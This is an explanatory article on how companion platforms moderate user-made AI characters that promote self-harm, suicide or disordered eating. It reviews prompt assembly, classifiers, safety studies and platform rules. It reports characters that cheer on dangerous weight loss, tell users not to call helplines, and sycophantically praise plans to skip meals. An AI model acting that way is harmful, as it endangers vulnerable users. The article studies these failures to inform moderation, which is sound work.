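# Moderating user-made AI characters that promote self-harm or disordered eating

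## How a user-made character works

Companion and roleplay platforms are websites and apps where people hold written conversations with AI characters. Most of these characters are user-made, meaning that a user writes the persona and the platform's language model plays it. A language model is an AI system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. To make a character, a user invents a persona, such as a ship's captain or a strict piano teacher, writes a few lines or a few pages about it and publishes it. Anyone on the platform can then open a chat with it.

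Some user-made characters encourage self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and moderators try to find them and limit the harm they do. A character produces new text in every chat, and that text depends on the creator, the model and the person chatting. This makes a character harder to moderate than a post on an ordinary social network, which stays as its author wrote it, so a moderator can read it and decide.

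### The platforms

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, points out that each user of the companion app Replika has a single companion and customises it for private use, whereas a Character.AI user can chat with any number of characters. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) leaves Replika out of its survey of 16 platforms for the same reason.

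The difference matters to a moderator because only the user sees harmful content they write into a Replika companion, while a public character can have a huge audience. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.76 million Character.AI characters between April and August 2025. The median character had exchanged 733 messages with all its users combined. Among the 1,468 most popular characters, the median was almost 29 million.

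Platform sizes are hard to compare, since everyone counts something different. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, a New York Times figure that Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, repeat. Estimates of how many characters it hosts run from over 10 million, in Blake and colleagues, to 18 million, in Kieserman and colleagues. It has roughly 21 million accounts in the United States, over 2 million of them belonging to minors, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026); a count of accounts may include people who left long ago. Chai, another app, gives a figure of about 5 million user-made characters in an undated guide for developers, Chai's *Prompt Guiding Explained*. For the web platforms, Wei and colleagues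 list monthly visits, which overstate the number of people because one person may visit every day:

| Platform | Monthly visits |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | over 100 million |
| JanitorAI | 102.8 million |
| SpicyChat | 34.4 million |
| PolyBuzz | 19.1 million |
| LoveScape | 17.2 million |
| CrushOn.AI | 16.2 million |
| Chub AI | 10.6 million |
| Joyland | 6.4 million |
| Talkie | 4.9 million |

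As of early December 2026, Character Technologies, Inc. still runs Character.AI under the supervision of a Delaware bankruptcy court. It filed for bankruptcy there in October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the platform and should take over around 31 December if the court approves, the company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

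### What the creator fills in

The character record is everything the creator enters. The example here is Bram the Clockmaker, a harmless invented character on Character.AI. The field limits below come from Kieserman and colleagues, who documented the creation page.

The creator begins with the name, which can be up to 20 characters long and appears both in listings and in the chat. The only other required field is the greeting, a message of up to 4,096 characters that opens each new conversation. In Bram's greeting, he looks up from a cuckoo clock and asks what the visitor has brought in. The greeting sets the scene for the user and, as Lee and Joseph note, for the model too. Creators can also tick a box that makes the model write a variation of the greeting for each new chat, so the opening line may differ from what the creator typed.

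The creator next writes a tagline of up to 50 characters, which helps people find the character, such as "Mends clocks and argues about time travel." The description, up to 500 characters, appears on Bram's profile page and covers his history and manner. The definition, up to 32,000 characters or around five thousand words of English, contains instructions for how the model should play the character. Bram's definition might describe him as seventy, patient, rude about digital watches and unwilling to admit that any clock is beyond repair, and include sample dialogue for the model to imitate. The creator can also add a picture, a voice and up to five tags from the platform's list.

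Two settings control who can see a character and its definition. The first is a checkbox that keeps the definition private. Wei and colleagues found that most characters and platforms do not show full definitions, so someone choosing a character usually has only its name, picture, greeting and a short introduction to go on. The platform still stores the hidden text and feeds it to the model. The second setting is visibility. Characters are public by default and appear in search and feeds. Only the creator can use a private character. An unlisted character does not appear in search or feeds, but anyone with the link can use it.

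Many records are short. Lee and Joseph crawled about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025 and found a long description in 33% of them and a definition in only 4%. Their crawler could collect only what the public pages displayed, so it probably missed many hidden definitions, and the true share of characters with one may be much higher. Creators also don't always use a record for a single character. Kieserman and colleagues found many records that define a whole family or classroom under one name.

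### From the record to a reply

The model stores nothing about Bram between messages. Each time the user sends a message, the platform assembles a new prompt, which is the text the model continues. Character.AI builds billions of prompts a day, according to Groeneveld in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese translation of a company post on prompt design.

The company published some of the code for this as *Prompt Poet*, a software package whose documentation includes a worked example from 2024. Suppose that Bram's visitor is a violinist called Jo, who asks about a watch that has stopped. Following that example, the prompt would run in this order:

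1. The date, then Bram's name with a title (apparently the tagline) and his description.
2. The definition, broken into lines, with a narrator as the speaker of each.
3. Jo's persona, a self-description that users can write once and carry from chat to chat.
4. Any message that Jo has pinned to keep it in the prompt.
5. The conversation so far, normally from the greeting down to Jo's question about the watch.
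6. Bram's name and a colon, as the cue for his next line.

A platform can also add its own text to the prompt. The simplest template in *Prompt Poet* includes a fixed line stating that the character is "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans". The fuller example in the list above has no such line. Both are samples, and Character.AI's production templates may differ. Groeneveld also describes a template that checks the topic of the user's message and adds material when the topic is homework. A platform could add safety instructions the same way when the topic is self-harm. The documentation for SillyTavern, an open-source chat program, lists another slot after the user's message for final instructions on how to reply.

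Kieserman and colleagues tested whether every field reaches the model by making 40 copies of one character, each with its age stated in only one field. Ten copies used the tagline, ten the description, ten the greeting and ten the definition. Asked how old it was, the character gave the right age 39 times and refused once. A tagline is therefore an instruction as well as a label, and a moderator who checks only the definition can miss text that shapes the replies. The researchers then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and with more contradictions the character became more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in the record. The test covered only one fact about one character, but it gives little support to the idea that a reassuring line in one field will cancel a harmful line in another.

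Prompts also have a maximum length, the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a chat outgrows the window, *Prompt Poet* keeps the parts that engineers have marked as permanent and cuts others. In the templates that Groeneveld shows, it cuts the oldest messages first. Chai drops the creator's sample dialogue as the real conversation grows. It always keeps the persona in the prompt but limits it to half the window, and if a persona is too long, Chai cuts it from the end. The last paragraphs of a long Chai persona may therefore never reach the model, even though a moderator would see them in the record.

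### Why the record does not settle what the character says

A character's record shows how its creator wants it to behave, which may differ from how it actually behaves, as Kieserman and colleagues note of their own data. Users, reporters and outside researchers also cannot see the character's definition. A platform's own moderators can read it, but they still cannot predict the character's replies from it.

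One reason is the model. Chai wrote its guide for outside developers competing to supply the model behind its characters, so the same record could run on different developers' systems. Some platforms let users pick the model and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Many platforms have also retrained general-purpose models to stay in persona and permit less restricted dialogue, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this retraining may weaken the models' original safety training.

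The user has at least as much influence as the creator. *Character book*, Character.AI's guide for creators, lists four things that shape a reply: the character's attributes, training from conversations (such as star ratings), the user's persona and the current conversation. It gives the example of a character built to play a word game, which may well go along if the user starts talking about something else. The same can happen with Bram. If Jo stops asking about watches and starts describing how little she has eaten this week, nothing in Bram's record is relevant, so the reply will come from the model's training and whatever the platform has added to the prompt. Jo's persona and pinned messages also matter, because she controls that text and it can stay in the prompt alongside the creator's.

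As a chat gets longer, the character's record makes up less of the prompt. Say that Bram's record takes up 1,500 tokens. It makes up nearly the whole prompt in the opening exchange, but only about 2.4% after 60,000 tokens of conversation. The rest is text that Jo and the model have written. In a small context window, the record limits how much of the conversation fits. The SillyTavern documentation estimates that a definition of 1,000 tokens leaves room for about three earlier exchanges in a window of 2,048 tokens. Characters can also drift. Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character*, an older guide for developers, warned that the company's model Claude might slip out of a role, particularly in long conversations. Drift could soften a harmful persona or turn a harmless one into something its creator never wrote.

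### What a moderator can act on

A platform can act on the record, the conversation or the account.

When a platform acts on a character's record, it affects everyone who might chat with the character. The platform can refuse to publish the character, make the creator change it, or take it down. It can also demote the character, which means leaving it online but lowering it in feeds and search or removing it from them. People who have the link can usually still open it.

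During a conversation, the platform can respond to problems that could not be predicted from the character's record. It can check Jo's message before the model receives it and check the reply before Jo sees it. It can block either one or show a crisis message, which points the user to a helpline or other support. These steps affect only that chat, so if the fault lies in the record, the next user gets the same character.

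The account may belong to the person chatting or to the creator. Restricting a creator can stop a series of characters. The 5.76 million characters that Kieserman and colleagues collected came from about 338,000 creators, an average of 17 each, though their method favoured prolific creators. The median user in Lee and Joseph's crawl had made two. Closing an account may not remove its characters. Kieserman and colleagues checked 50 public characters that were missing from their creators' pages and found that 37 were still open to users although the creators' pages had gone. They infer that Character.AI may keep characters online after their creators' accounts become inactive. If so, a moderator who bans a creator would have to remove the characters' records separately.

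### Blocklists, classifiers and their errors

No company can have people read millions of records and every message, so automatic tools do most of the sorting. The simplest is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that a platform rejects or flags. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI applies a basic keyword filter like this when creators fill in the form. But they also found a character whose text described it as a "pedophile", and it was still online several months after they reported it.

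A classifier is a model that assigns text or images to categories such as "promotes self-harm". It can consider a whole passage, so it can catch a harmful character that uses no listed word and pass a recovery story that uses several. It also flags some harmless items and misses some harmful ones. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, reflects the first kind of error. Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, reflects the second.

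In a made-up example, creators publish 10,000 characters in a day, and 100 of them promote self-harm. The classifier flags 150 characters, 80 of which promote self-harm. Its precision, the share of flagged characters that are harmful, is 80 out of 150, or 53%. Its recall, the share of harmful characters that it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Setting it to flag only the clearest cases would usually raise precision and lower recall.

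Researchers often combine the two into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The hypothetical classifier has an F1 of 0.64. Wei and colleagues built a real classifier that identifies less safe characters with an F1 of 0.81. That F1 could come from 81% precision and 81% recall, or from 72% on one and 93% on the other, and moderators would have to use those two classifiers very differently. The classifier was also built to find characters that do badly on a general safety benchmark, so its F1 is weak evidence of how well it would find characters that promote self-harm.

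Precision depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If only 10 of the day's 10,000 characters were harmful, the same made-up classifier would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 71 harmless ones, so precision would fall from 53% to about 10%. A reviewer would open roughly nine harmless characters for every harmful one.

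## What harmful characters do and how common they are

On several platforms, reporters and researchers have found characters that promote disordered eating, self-harm or suicide, often by searching for obvious words. None of them worked out what share of all characters these make up. Other researchers, using test questions or simulated users, found high rates of unsafe replies even from ordinary characters.

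### The recurring types

Most of what outsiders know comes from three investigations. In 2024, Dupré's *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* examined suicide-themed characters for the technology news site Futurism. A few weeks later, Futurism tested eating-disorder characters on Character.AI. In March 2025, *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, covered five platforms.

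Coach characters urge the user to eat less. Futurism's testers set their age to 16 and gave one coach a height and weight in the healthy range, then a goal weight that would have left them dangerously underweight, and the coach cheered them on. Another told them that their healthy weight was too high and suggested eating alone, out of their family's sight. Some coaches insulted Graphika's analysts in the opening line. The analysts also found a friendlier type of character, the "buddy", which claims to be restricting food too. When an analyst mentioned fasting, one buddy cheerfully replied that it was also fasting. Coaches and buddies both produce pro-ana content, which presents anorexia or other disordered eating as desirable or as a way of life.

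The false recovery helper offers support but hinders recovery. Futurism tested a "virtual boyfriend" whose profile promised comfort for people with eating disorders. When the testers mentioned a helpline, the character forbade them to call and said that only it could help. It also told them that doctors know nothing about eating disorders. Other self-described experts gave diet advice. Dupré found the same pattern among characters that claimed skill in suicide prevention, one of which became combative when asked for a helpline number. A moderator who read only these characters' profiles would see words like "support" and "recovery" and might well approve the characters.

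Some characters make an eating disorder or self-harm part of a romance. Futurism found some that open with a partner comforting the user after a relapse. Graphika describes a "toxic boyfriend" who encourages the user not to eat, and scenes in which a celebrity discovers the user self-harming.

The suicide-themed confidant invites the user to talk about suicide or role-play it. Dupré tested a character whose profile offered help with depression and suicidal thoughts, but whose greeting cast the user as about to attempt suicide. Another character, whose stated age was 15, talked romantically about dying together after Dupré told it that the user was also 15.

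These characters are hard to distinguish from acceptable fiction. Graphika notes that some self-harm characters begin by talking only about their own self-harm, without urging the user to do anything. Some people also find dark role-play useful. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Reddit user who acts out situations that once set off mental health episodes and calls this an important part of recovery.

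Clinical definitions of harm cover more than the obvious cases. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a paper on chatbots and eating disorders, cites a list of seven kinds of harm that Winecoff and Klyman drew up with clinicians. The list includes encouraging disordered behaviour, helping users hide symptoms, reinforcing their negative beliefs about themselves and presenting narrow ideas about who develops an eating disorder. A blocklist would be unlikely to catch the last of these. According to both the paper and Alexis Conasan, an eating disorder therapist whom Futurism interviewed, advice on diet or exercise can look benign and still do harm. The same reply may therefore be fine for one user and dangerous for another, and the character's record doesn't show who is reading.

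### What the searches counted

Futurism's reporters searched Character.AI for simple keywords, chatted with some of the characters they found and described the conversations. Dupré reports "dozens" of suicide-themed characters, but the eating-disorder article gives no total. Both articles give chat counts for individual characters: more than 13,900 for one coach, more than 2,600 for the virtual boyfriend and 1.5 million for the suicide-themed character with the supportive profile.

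These figures probably count messages rather than people, since Kieserman and colleagues describe Character.AI's popularity figure as total message exchanges across all users. One devoted user could account for thousands of messages. By that measure, the coach had about 19 times the traffic of the median character, but even the character with 1.5 million had far less traffic than the platform's most popular ones.

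Graphika searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters active on 31 January 2025, using a set of search terms for each platform and each kind of harm. Its analysts also studied Reddit posts about character chatbots and a map of accounts on X interested in eating disorders and self-harm. They give three kinds of result:

- They found more than 10,000 characters presented as sexualised minors, nearly all of them on Chub AI, where creators had labelled them openly.
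- They found no more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters on any platform, out of tens or hundreds of thousands.
- For eating disorders and self-harm they give no total, only types, examples and chat counts, the highest of them a little over 15,000.

Graphika found that some creators of eating-disorder characters disguise the topic. A count like the figure of 10,000 depends on how openly creators label their work, so it is not a reliable guide to the number of eating-disorder characters.

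Keyword searches miss unlisted characters, those whose harmful text is in a hidden definition, and those whose written text is harmless but whose replies are harmful. They also return recovery stories and sincere attempts at support, so counting every result as harmful overstates how many harmful characters the search found. Testing each character can correct the count, but the tester's messages shape the replies. A reporter who poses as a 16-year-old with a dangerous goal learns how the character responds to such a user, which is important, but not how it usually behaves.

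The searches also don't show what share of characters are harmful. Character.AI told Futurism that users create hundreds of thousands of characters every day, so a few dozen harmful ones could be nearly all that remain or a small part of a much larger number. The investigations do establish that in 2024 anyone could find these characters with an ordinary search, and that Character.AI's checks had let them through.

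A random sample would give a share. The nearest thing to one comes from Kieserman and colleagues, who coded 1,000 randomly chosen English-language Character.AI records and 1,468 of the most popular:

| Theme in the record | Random sample | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Violence or abuse | 12% | 22% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 9% | 18% |
| Power imbalance | 16% | 26% |

Much of this is ordinary romantic fiction, with mafia bosses and jealous boyfriends, and none of the three themes is self-harm or disordered eating. A sample of 1,000 would also be too small to measure a rare problem. If reviewers read 1,000 random records and found no character that promotes self-harm, the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size means the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%. On a platform with 18 million characters, that would be up to about 54,000 characters.

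### The test of 16 platforms

Wei and colleagues instead measured characters' replies. On each of 16 platforms, they chose 100 of the most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing, 3,200 in total. They divided 5,000 questions from *SALAD-Bench* (2024), a public set of test questions about unsafe topics, into lists of 50. Each character answered one list, so each group of 100 characters covered all 5,000 questions.

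The researchers started a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row, because some platforms cut answers short and some characters give a fixed first reply whatever the user writes. A language model called MD-Judge then rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 3 or higher as unsafe. To check these ratings, they labelled 500 answers by hand. MD-Judge had 85% precision and 88% recall against those labels.

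On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% on the same test, though newer models have since replaced them. Among the platforms, Joyland had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at about 80%, and LoveScape had the lowest, at just under 39%. Character.AI had the third lowest. Every general-purpose model scored below 25%, which was lower than any platform.

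The 65.1% figure comes only from the benchmark's "attack-enhanced" questions, which are harder for a model to handle safely, so it does not mean that two in three replies on these platforms are unsafe. Someone who asks Bram the Clockmaker about a broken watch will almost certainly get a harmless answer. The test also used single questions, while much of the worry about companions concerns long conversations. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and name longer tests as the next step.

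Scores also varied between characters on the same platform, by more than chance would explain. Popular characters did worse than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The researchers then compared each character with the average for its platform:

| Feature of the character | Unsafe answers, compared with the platform's average |
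|---|---|
| Villain, criminal or sex worker | more than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about 13 points higher |
| The user's enemy | 8 points higher |
| The user's lover | 7 points higher |
| The user's friend | 4 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about 10 points lower |

These are correlations, and the features overlap, since villains tend to be cruel. Wei and colleagues trained their classifier on these features. For self-harm, though, the pattern could mislead a moderator because it links harm to villains. The false recovery helper presents itself as kind and supportive, so it would probably look safer than average.

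It is also unclear how much, if at all, the test covers self-harm. Its 16 categories include toxic content, fraud, defamation, privacy and risky financial practices, and none has suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its name. *SALAD-Bench* illustrates toxic content with insults, child abuse and violence, and dangerous information with fake news, government secrets and leaks of financial data. Encouragement to stop eating might come under bad medical advice, which the benchmark treats as misinformation, or under persuasion and manipulation. But Wei and colleagues report results only for the 16 broad categories, so results for any questions on self-harm cannot be separated from the rest.

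Their study is good evidence that characters were easier to push into unsafe answers than general-purpose models. It gives no rate for self-harm or disordered eating, but the researchers have published the questions and answers, so someone could calculate a rate for self-harm from any that concern it.

### Simulated users in distress

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) is a smaller study that deals with the topic directly. It used a language model to play nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic beliefs of the incel movement. A clinical psychologist reviewed the profiles. Each simulated person first exchanged 40 rounds of small talk with Replika, then went through nine risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 labelled every reply as harmful or not.

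It labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. The rate was highest for the two people with eating disorders, at 26.6%, and it differed sharply between scenarios:

| Simulated person | Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Plans to compensate for having eaten | 62.5% |
| Eating disorder | Feels judged for not eating | 62.5% |
| Eating disorder | Vows to skip meals | 56.2% |
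| Eating disorder | Wants to hide restriction from family | 43.8% |
| Depression | Prefers isolation to other people | 46.9% |
| Depression | Describes self-harm as a way to cope | 6.2% |
| Depression | Has passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression | Has active suicidal thoughts | 0% |

Each percentage seems to come from only about 32 replies, so small differences mean little. The gap between eating disorders and suicide is still too large to dismiss. Replika usually responded adequately to mentions of suicide but often failed when someone described not eating as discipline. In one exchange, the simulated person felt guilty about eating and asked for help to eat nothing the next day. Replika praised their determination and promised its support.

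The researchers then repeated the test on Character.AI. They chose two widely used neutral characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, because characters with openly toxic traits could have inflated the result. GPT-5 labelled 35.7% of the 1,586 replies harmful.

That is a high rate for characters that nobody designed to do harm, but it comes from only two characters out of many millions, and from simulated people whom the researchers steered into danger. The labels are also rough. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers on 86.8% of the 250 hand-labelled Replika exchanges, so the true Replika figure could differ noticeably from 15.2%. The same label also covers everything from a mildly unhelpful reply to a dangerous one.

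### The creator or the model

If neutral characters respond this badly, creators' choices cannot fully explain the harm. On both apps, most of the harm came from supportive replies. When a simulated person on Character.AI announced a plan to do something risky and the character replied supportively, GPT-5 labelled the reply harmful 60.3% of the time. Chatbots tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), and this tendency is probably stronger in companions.

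Other evidence suggests that the models themselves are part of the problem. Graphika's analysts easily got coach-style talk from leading general-purpose chatbots. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes simulated crises with several models and groups the harmful replies by type. Of the 1,952 replies that encouraged restrictive eating, GPT-5 produced 32%, while Google's Gemma and a model from Sao10K, a developer known for role-play models, produced 29% each. These are shares of the harmful replies, not failure rates, so they don't show which model is safest, but they do show that the problem is not confined to role-play models.

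Wei and colleagues' results also fit this. The best and worst platforms differed by about 41 points, while the riskiest kinds of character were roughly 15 points above their platform's average. Some platforms specialise in adult content, so part of the gap between platforms may come from the characters they host rather than from their models.

The creator's choices still matter. The creator usually writes the greeting, and a coach's greeting can insult users before they type anything. A name and tagline that advertise the topic also attract people who are looking for it. Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating disorder prevention and reviewed Futurism's transcripts, said that people who seek out these characters are "probably already at high risk". A neutral boyfriend character may give the same bad reply, but most of its users will never ask a question that prompts it.

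To divide the blame between a character's creator and the platform, someone would have to send the same simulated users to a coach and to a neutral character on the same platform and compare the replies. Juneja and Lomidze tested only neutral characters. Their result still shows that removing harmful characters will not solve the problem, because a user can take the same request to an ordinary character and may get a similar answer. The platform runs the model in both cases, so it is responsible for the model's contribution whatever the creator wrote.

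### Three different quantities

Headlines about dangerous chatbots often fail to distinguish between the share of characters that are harmful, the share of replies that are unsafe, and the harm that users suffer. These can differ enormously. A platform might have 100 coach characters that have each sent 5,000 replies, half of them harmful, for a total of 250,000 harmful replies. It might also have one popular companion that has sent 29 million replies, 1% of them harmful, for a total of 290,000. Removing all 100 coaches would leave more than half of the harmful replies, but it might still prevent more than half of the harm if the coaches' users are much more vulnerable than the companion's.

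None of these investigations measured the share of characters that promote self-harm or disordered eating. Futurism and Graphika showed that such characters exist and are easy to find, and Kieserman and colleagues measured other themes. A platform could estimate this share by reviewing a large random sample of its records, including the characters' hidden definitions.

Researchers have measured the share of unsafe replies only in tests, and only the platforms could calculate it for real conversations. The figures of 65.1%, 35.7% and 15.2% come from tests with different questions, characters and judges, so ranking them against one another makes no sense.

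Harm to users is the hardest to measure. The lawsuit behind Dupré's article alleges that a Character.AI character played a role in the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Even if a court accepted the allegation, one case would not show how often such harm occurs. Sonneville told Futurism that older forms of pro-ana content raise the risk of disordered eating, but that researchers have not yet studied pro-ana chatbots well. Sonneville worries about the amount of exposure, because a conversation continues and adapts to the person.

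*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 adults who spent a week chatting with characters on a research platform that imitated Character.AI, and then a week without them. People who began with few signs of depression, loneliness or social anxiety stayed fairly stable. The more vulnerable groups felt better while chatting, but their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their depressive symptoms worsened after they stopped.

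Everyone in the study used the characters, so without a comparison group it cannot show whether the characters caused the change. The researchers modelled the characters on popular ones from Character.AI and did not set out to test harmful ones. They also excluded anyone with a current serious mental health condition, which probably left out many of the people most likely to look for a coach or a suicide-themed confidant.

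## What platform rules and laws forbid

Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chai all prohibit characters that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, although Chai's ban covers only "severe" eating disorders. Their rules differ more in how they treat fiction. Laws also impose duties on the companies, but most protect minors or concern suicide and self-harm. So when an adult finds a character that promotes disordered eating, the main protection is usually the platform's own rules.

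### What the platforms ban

Character.AI tells users to be mindful when they discuss self-harm, eating disorders or suicide, and prohibits promoting, glorifying or encouraging them. The ban includes extreme fitness content and body shaming "that could promote eating disorders". This wording comes from *Wellbeing and Self-Harm Content Prohibition*, a May 2026 record by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and found the same text in October. Futurism traced the older ban on self-harm back to at least October 2023, a year before Dupré found dozens of suicide-themed characters on the platform.

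JanitorAI has the most detailed rules. Its *Suicide And Self-harm*, updated in April 2026, bans any encouragement of self-harm or suicide, including indirect suggestions, coded language and jokes. It also bans tips and instructions for self-harm, and stories that make it look romantic or inevitable. A character may still have a history of self-harm, or harm itself during the story, if the story treats this seriously. The rules for pictures are stricter. Moderators remove anything beyond minor references such as faint scars, and a creator who uses real-life images of suicide loses the account immediately.

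The April update also changed the rule on eating disorders. JanitorAI's earlier *Content Guidelines* (2025) mentioned them only as something a character must not use to target or encourage other people. The new version also bans presenting them as "desirable, competitive, aesthetic, or inspirational". That is close to a definition of pro-ana content, and it covers a character that makes starvation look glamorous without telling anyone to try it. The older ban on glorifying self-harm may already have covered such a character, but the new wording is more explicit.

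Chai's *End User License Agreement* (2026) prohibits content that encourages, promotes or gives "actionable instructions" for suicide, deliberate self-injury or "severe eating disorders". The word "severe" is a problem because a coach character that urges users to skip lunch may be promoting something that is not yet severe, and a moderator cannot diagnose the user. Chai presents its rules as a way to comply with laws including Australia's Online Safety Act, but the Australian regulator, eSafety, uses a wider definition. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* includes any eating disorder and any "behaviour associated with an eating disorder". Chai also reserves the right to screen or delete anything users create, but accepts no obligation to monitor it.

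When eSafety questioned Chub AI and Nomi in October 2025, Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm. Nomi's terms referred to unlawful material but did not specifically prohibit using the app for instruction in self-harm or suicide. Either company may have changed its terms since. Nomi told eSafety that it later added a hidden instruction to every character to reject encouragement of self-harm. That may improve the replies, but unlike a written rule, it does not warn creators in advance or give moderators a clear ground for removing a character.

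| Platform and date of rules | What it bans | What it allows | Private characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, May 2026 | Promoting, glorifying or encouraging self-harm, suicide or eating disorders | "Mindful" discussion | No exception in the clause |
| JanitorAI, April and June 2026 | Encouraging or glamorising them, or giving tips | Serious stories, with a label | Covered |
| Chai, July 2026 | Encouraging, promoting or giving instructions for suicide, self-injury or "severe" eating disorders | Other dark fiction, for adults only | Covered |
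| Chub AI, October 2025 | No specific ban on promoting self-harm or suicide | Not specified | Not specified |
| Nomi, October 2025 | No specific ban on instruction in self-harm or suicide | Not specified | All characters are private |

As written, these rules usually cover private characters. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary* applies the company's principles to "all content on the platform", including characters, personas, tags and usernames. Its examples include public chats but not private ones. eSafety's guide to Chai notes that creators can make a character public or private. Chai's ban covers generating the content as well as sharing it, so it applies to both private characters and private chats. On Nomi, users cannot share their characters at all.

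### Fiction with a label

JanitorAI allows dark fiction if the creator labels it. JanitorAI's *Dead Dove and Content Warnings*, updated in June 2026, requires a character that involves self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder to have a "Dead Dove" tag and a specific warning that users can see before they start chatting. Writers on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own use the same tag to tell readers to take a story's other tags literally, as a college student explains in USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Dead Dove*.

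The label does not make banned content acceptable. If a creator leaves the label off, moderators normally correct the tags and keep the character online, removing it only when the misuse is repeated or malicious. Creators only need to label themes they have written into the character, so an ordinary boyfriend character needs no warning, even if it would respond to a user with an eating disorder as badly as the neutral characters that Juneja and Lomidze tested.

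JanitorAI points out that labels let people block themes they want to avoid, but also make those themes easier to find for people who want them. This does little harm for a theme such as organised crime. For eating disorders, the people who use a tag to find characters may include those at the highest risk.

### Three invented characters

The difference between promotion, depiction and support is easier to see in examples. None of the following characters is real.

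Maren is a running coach character whose definition tells the model to praise users for missing meals and mock their bodies when they eat, though nothing in her record mentions an eating disorder. Character.AI's rules forbid her because she encourages disordered eating and shames the user's body. JanitorAI's rules forbid her because she presents disordered eating as desirable, and adding a label would not make her acceptable.

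Suppose Maren's creator then deletes the lines about food and bodies, leaving a coach who pushes users through punishing workouts and insults them for resting. Character.AI could still remove her, because its ban covers extreme fitness content that "could promote" eating disorders. JanitorAI would have a weaker case, since a moderator would first have to decide that the workouts were self-destructive. Character.AI's broader rule helps moderators catch coaches whose creators avoid mentioning eating disorders, but it also lets them remove a fairly ordinary drill sergeant character.

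Ilse is a boarding-school student hiding an eating disorder, and the user plays her roommate. Character.AI bans "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence", according to ConductAtlas, but its clause on self-harm and eating disorders does not mention depiction. Read literally, that clause permits Ilse and does not require a label. JanitorAI also permits her, with the Dead Dove tag and a warning, if the story treats her illness seriously.

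Much depends on how the creator writes Ilse. If her greeting dwells on how delicate and lovely she looks, moderators might reasonably disagree about whether that is glorification. A user could also turn Ilse into the kind of "buddy" that Graphika found by playing a roommate who wants to stop eating too, although her creator wrote nothing of the sort. The creator policy of ISEKAI ZERO, another roleplay platform, covers only content that creators "directly author and control", such as profiles, images and first messages. That is fair to Ilse's creator, but it leaves the platform responsible for her replies.

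Theo is an older-brother figure who has recovered from an eating disorder and offers to listen. His record doesn't promote self-harm or disordered eating, so neither platform's ban on promotion applies to it. But Character.AI also prohibits users from giving or seeking medical advice, according to ConductAtlas' *Professional Advice Prohibition*. A user who asks Theo for a meal plan arguably breaks that rule, as does a creator who designs him to provide one.

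JanitorAI makes an exception for self-harm themes in serious stories, but a character who simply offers support may not qualify. Theo would also need the Dead Dove tag, because his record mentions eating disorders. The tag means that a character presents its themes "explicitly, seriously, or without softening", which doesn't fit a character meant to be comforting. People who block the tag to protect their recovery would never see him.

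A false recovery helper could also have a record identical to Theo's. Futurism found characters on Character.AI that claimed expertise in self-harm "support" but often began graphic self-harm roleplay as soon as the chat opened. Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026) reports that test conversations with five of the platform's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters revealed weak guardrails and sycophancy. A moderator can reject Maren after reading her definition, but to judge Theo, they would have to test how he replies to someone who is struggling.

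### How strict the rules should be

The case for strict bans starts with research on older kinds of pro-ana content. Sonneville, the eating disorder researcher, told Futurism that exposure to it also worsens body image and makes people more likely to adopt thinness as an ideal. A chat may be worse than a story because someone reading a novel about Ilse observes her illness, while someone chatting with her takes part in the scene and can ask her questions. A strict ban is also easier to enforce, since moderators can agree fairly quickly on whether a character is built around an eating disorder but will often disagree about whether it treats the subject seriously enough.

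The case against banning the whole subject is that a ban would remove Ilse and Theo along with Maren. Fiction writers have good reasons to portray suicide and eating disorders, and an honest portrayal may be bleak. People in recovery could lose characters and roleplay that help them, including the kind of dark roleplay that a Reddit user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues found important. They might also conclude that they are not supposed to talk about their illness.

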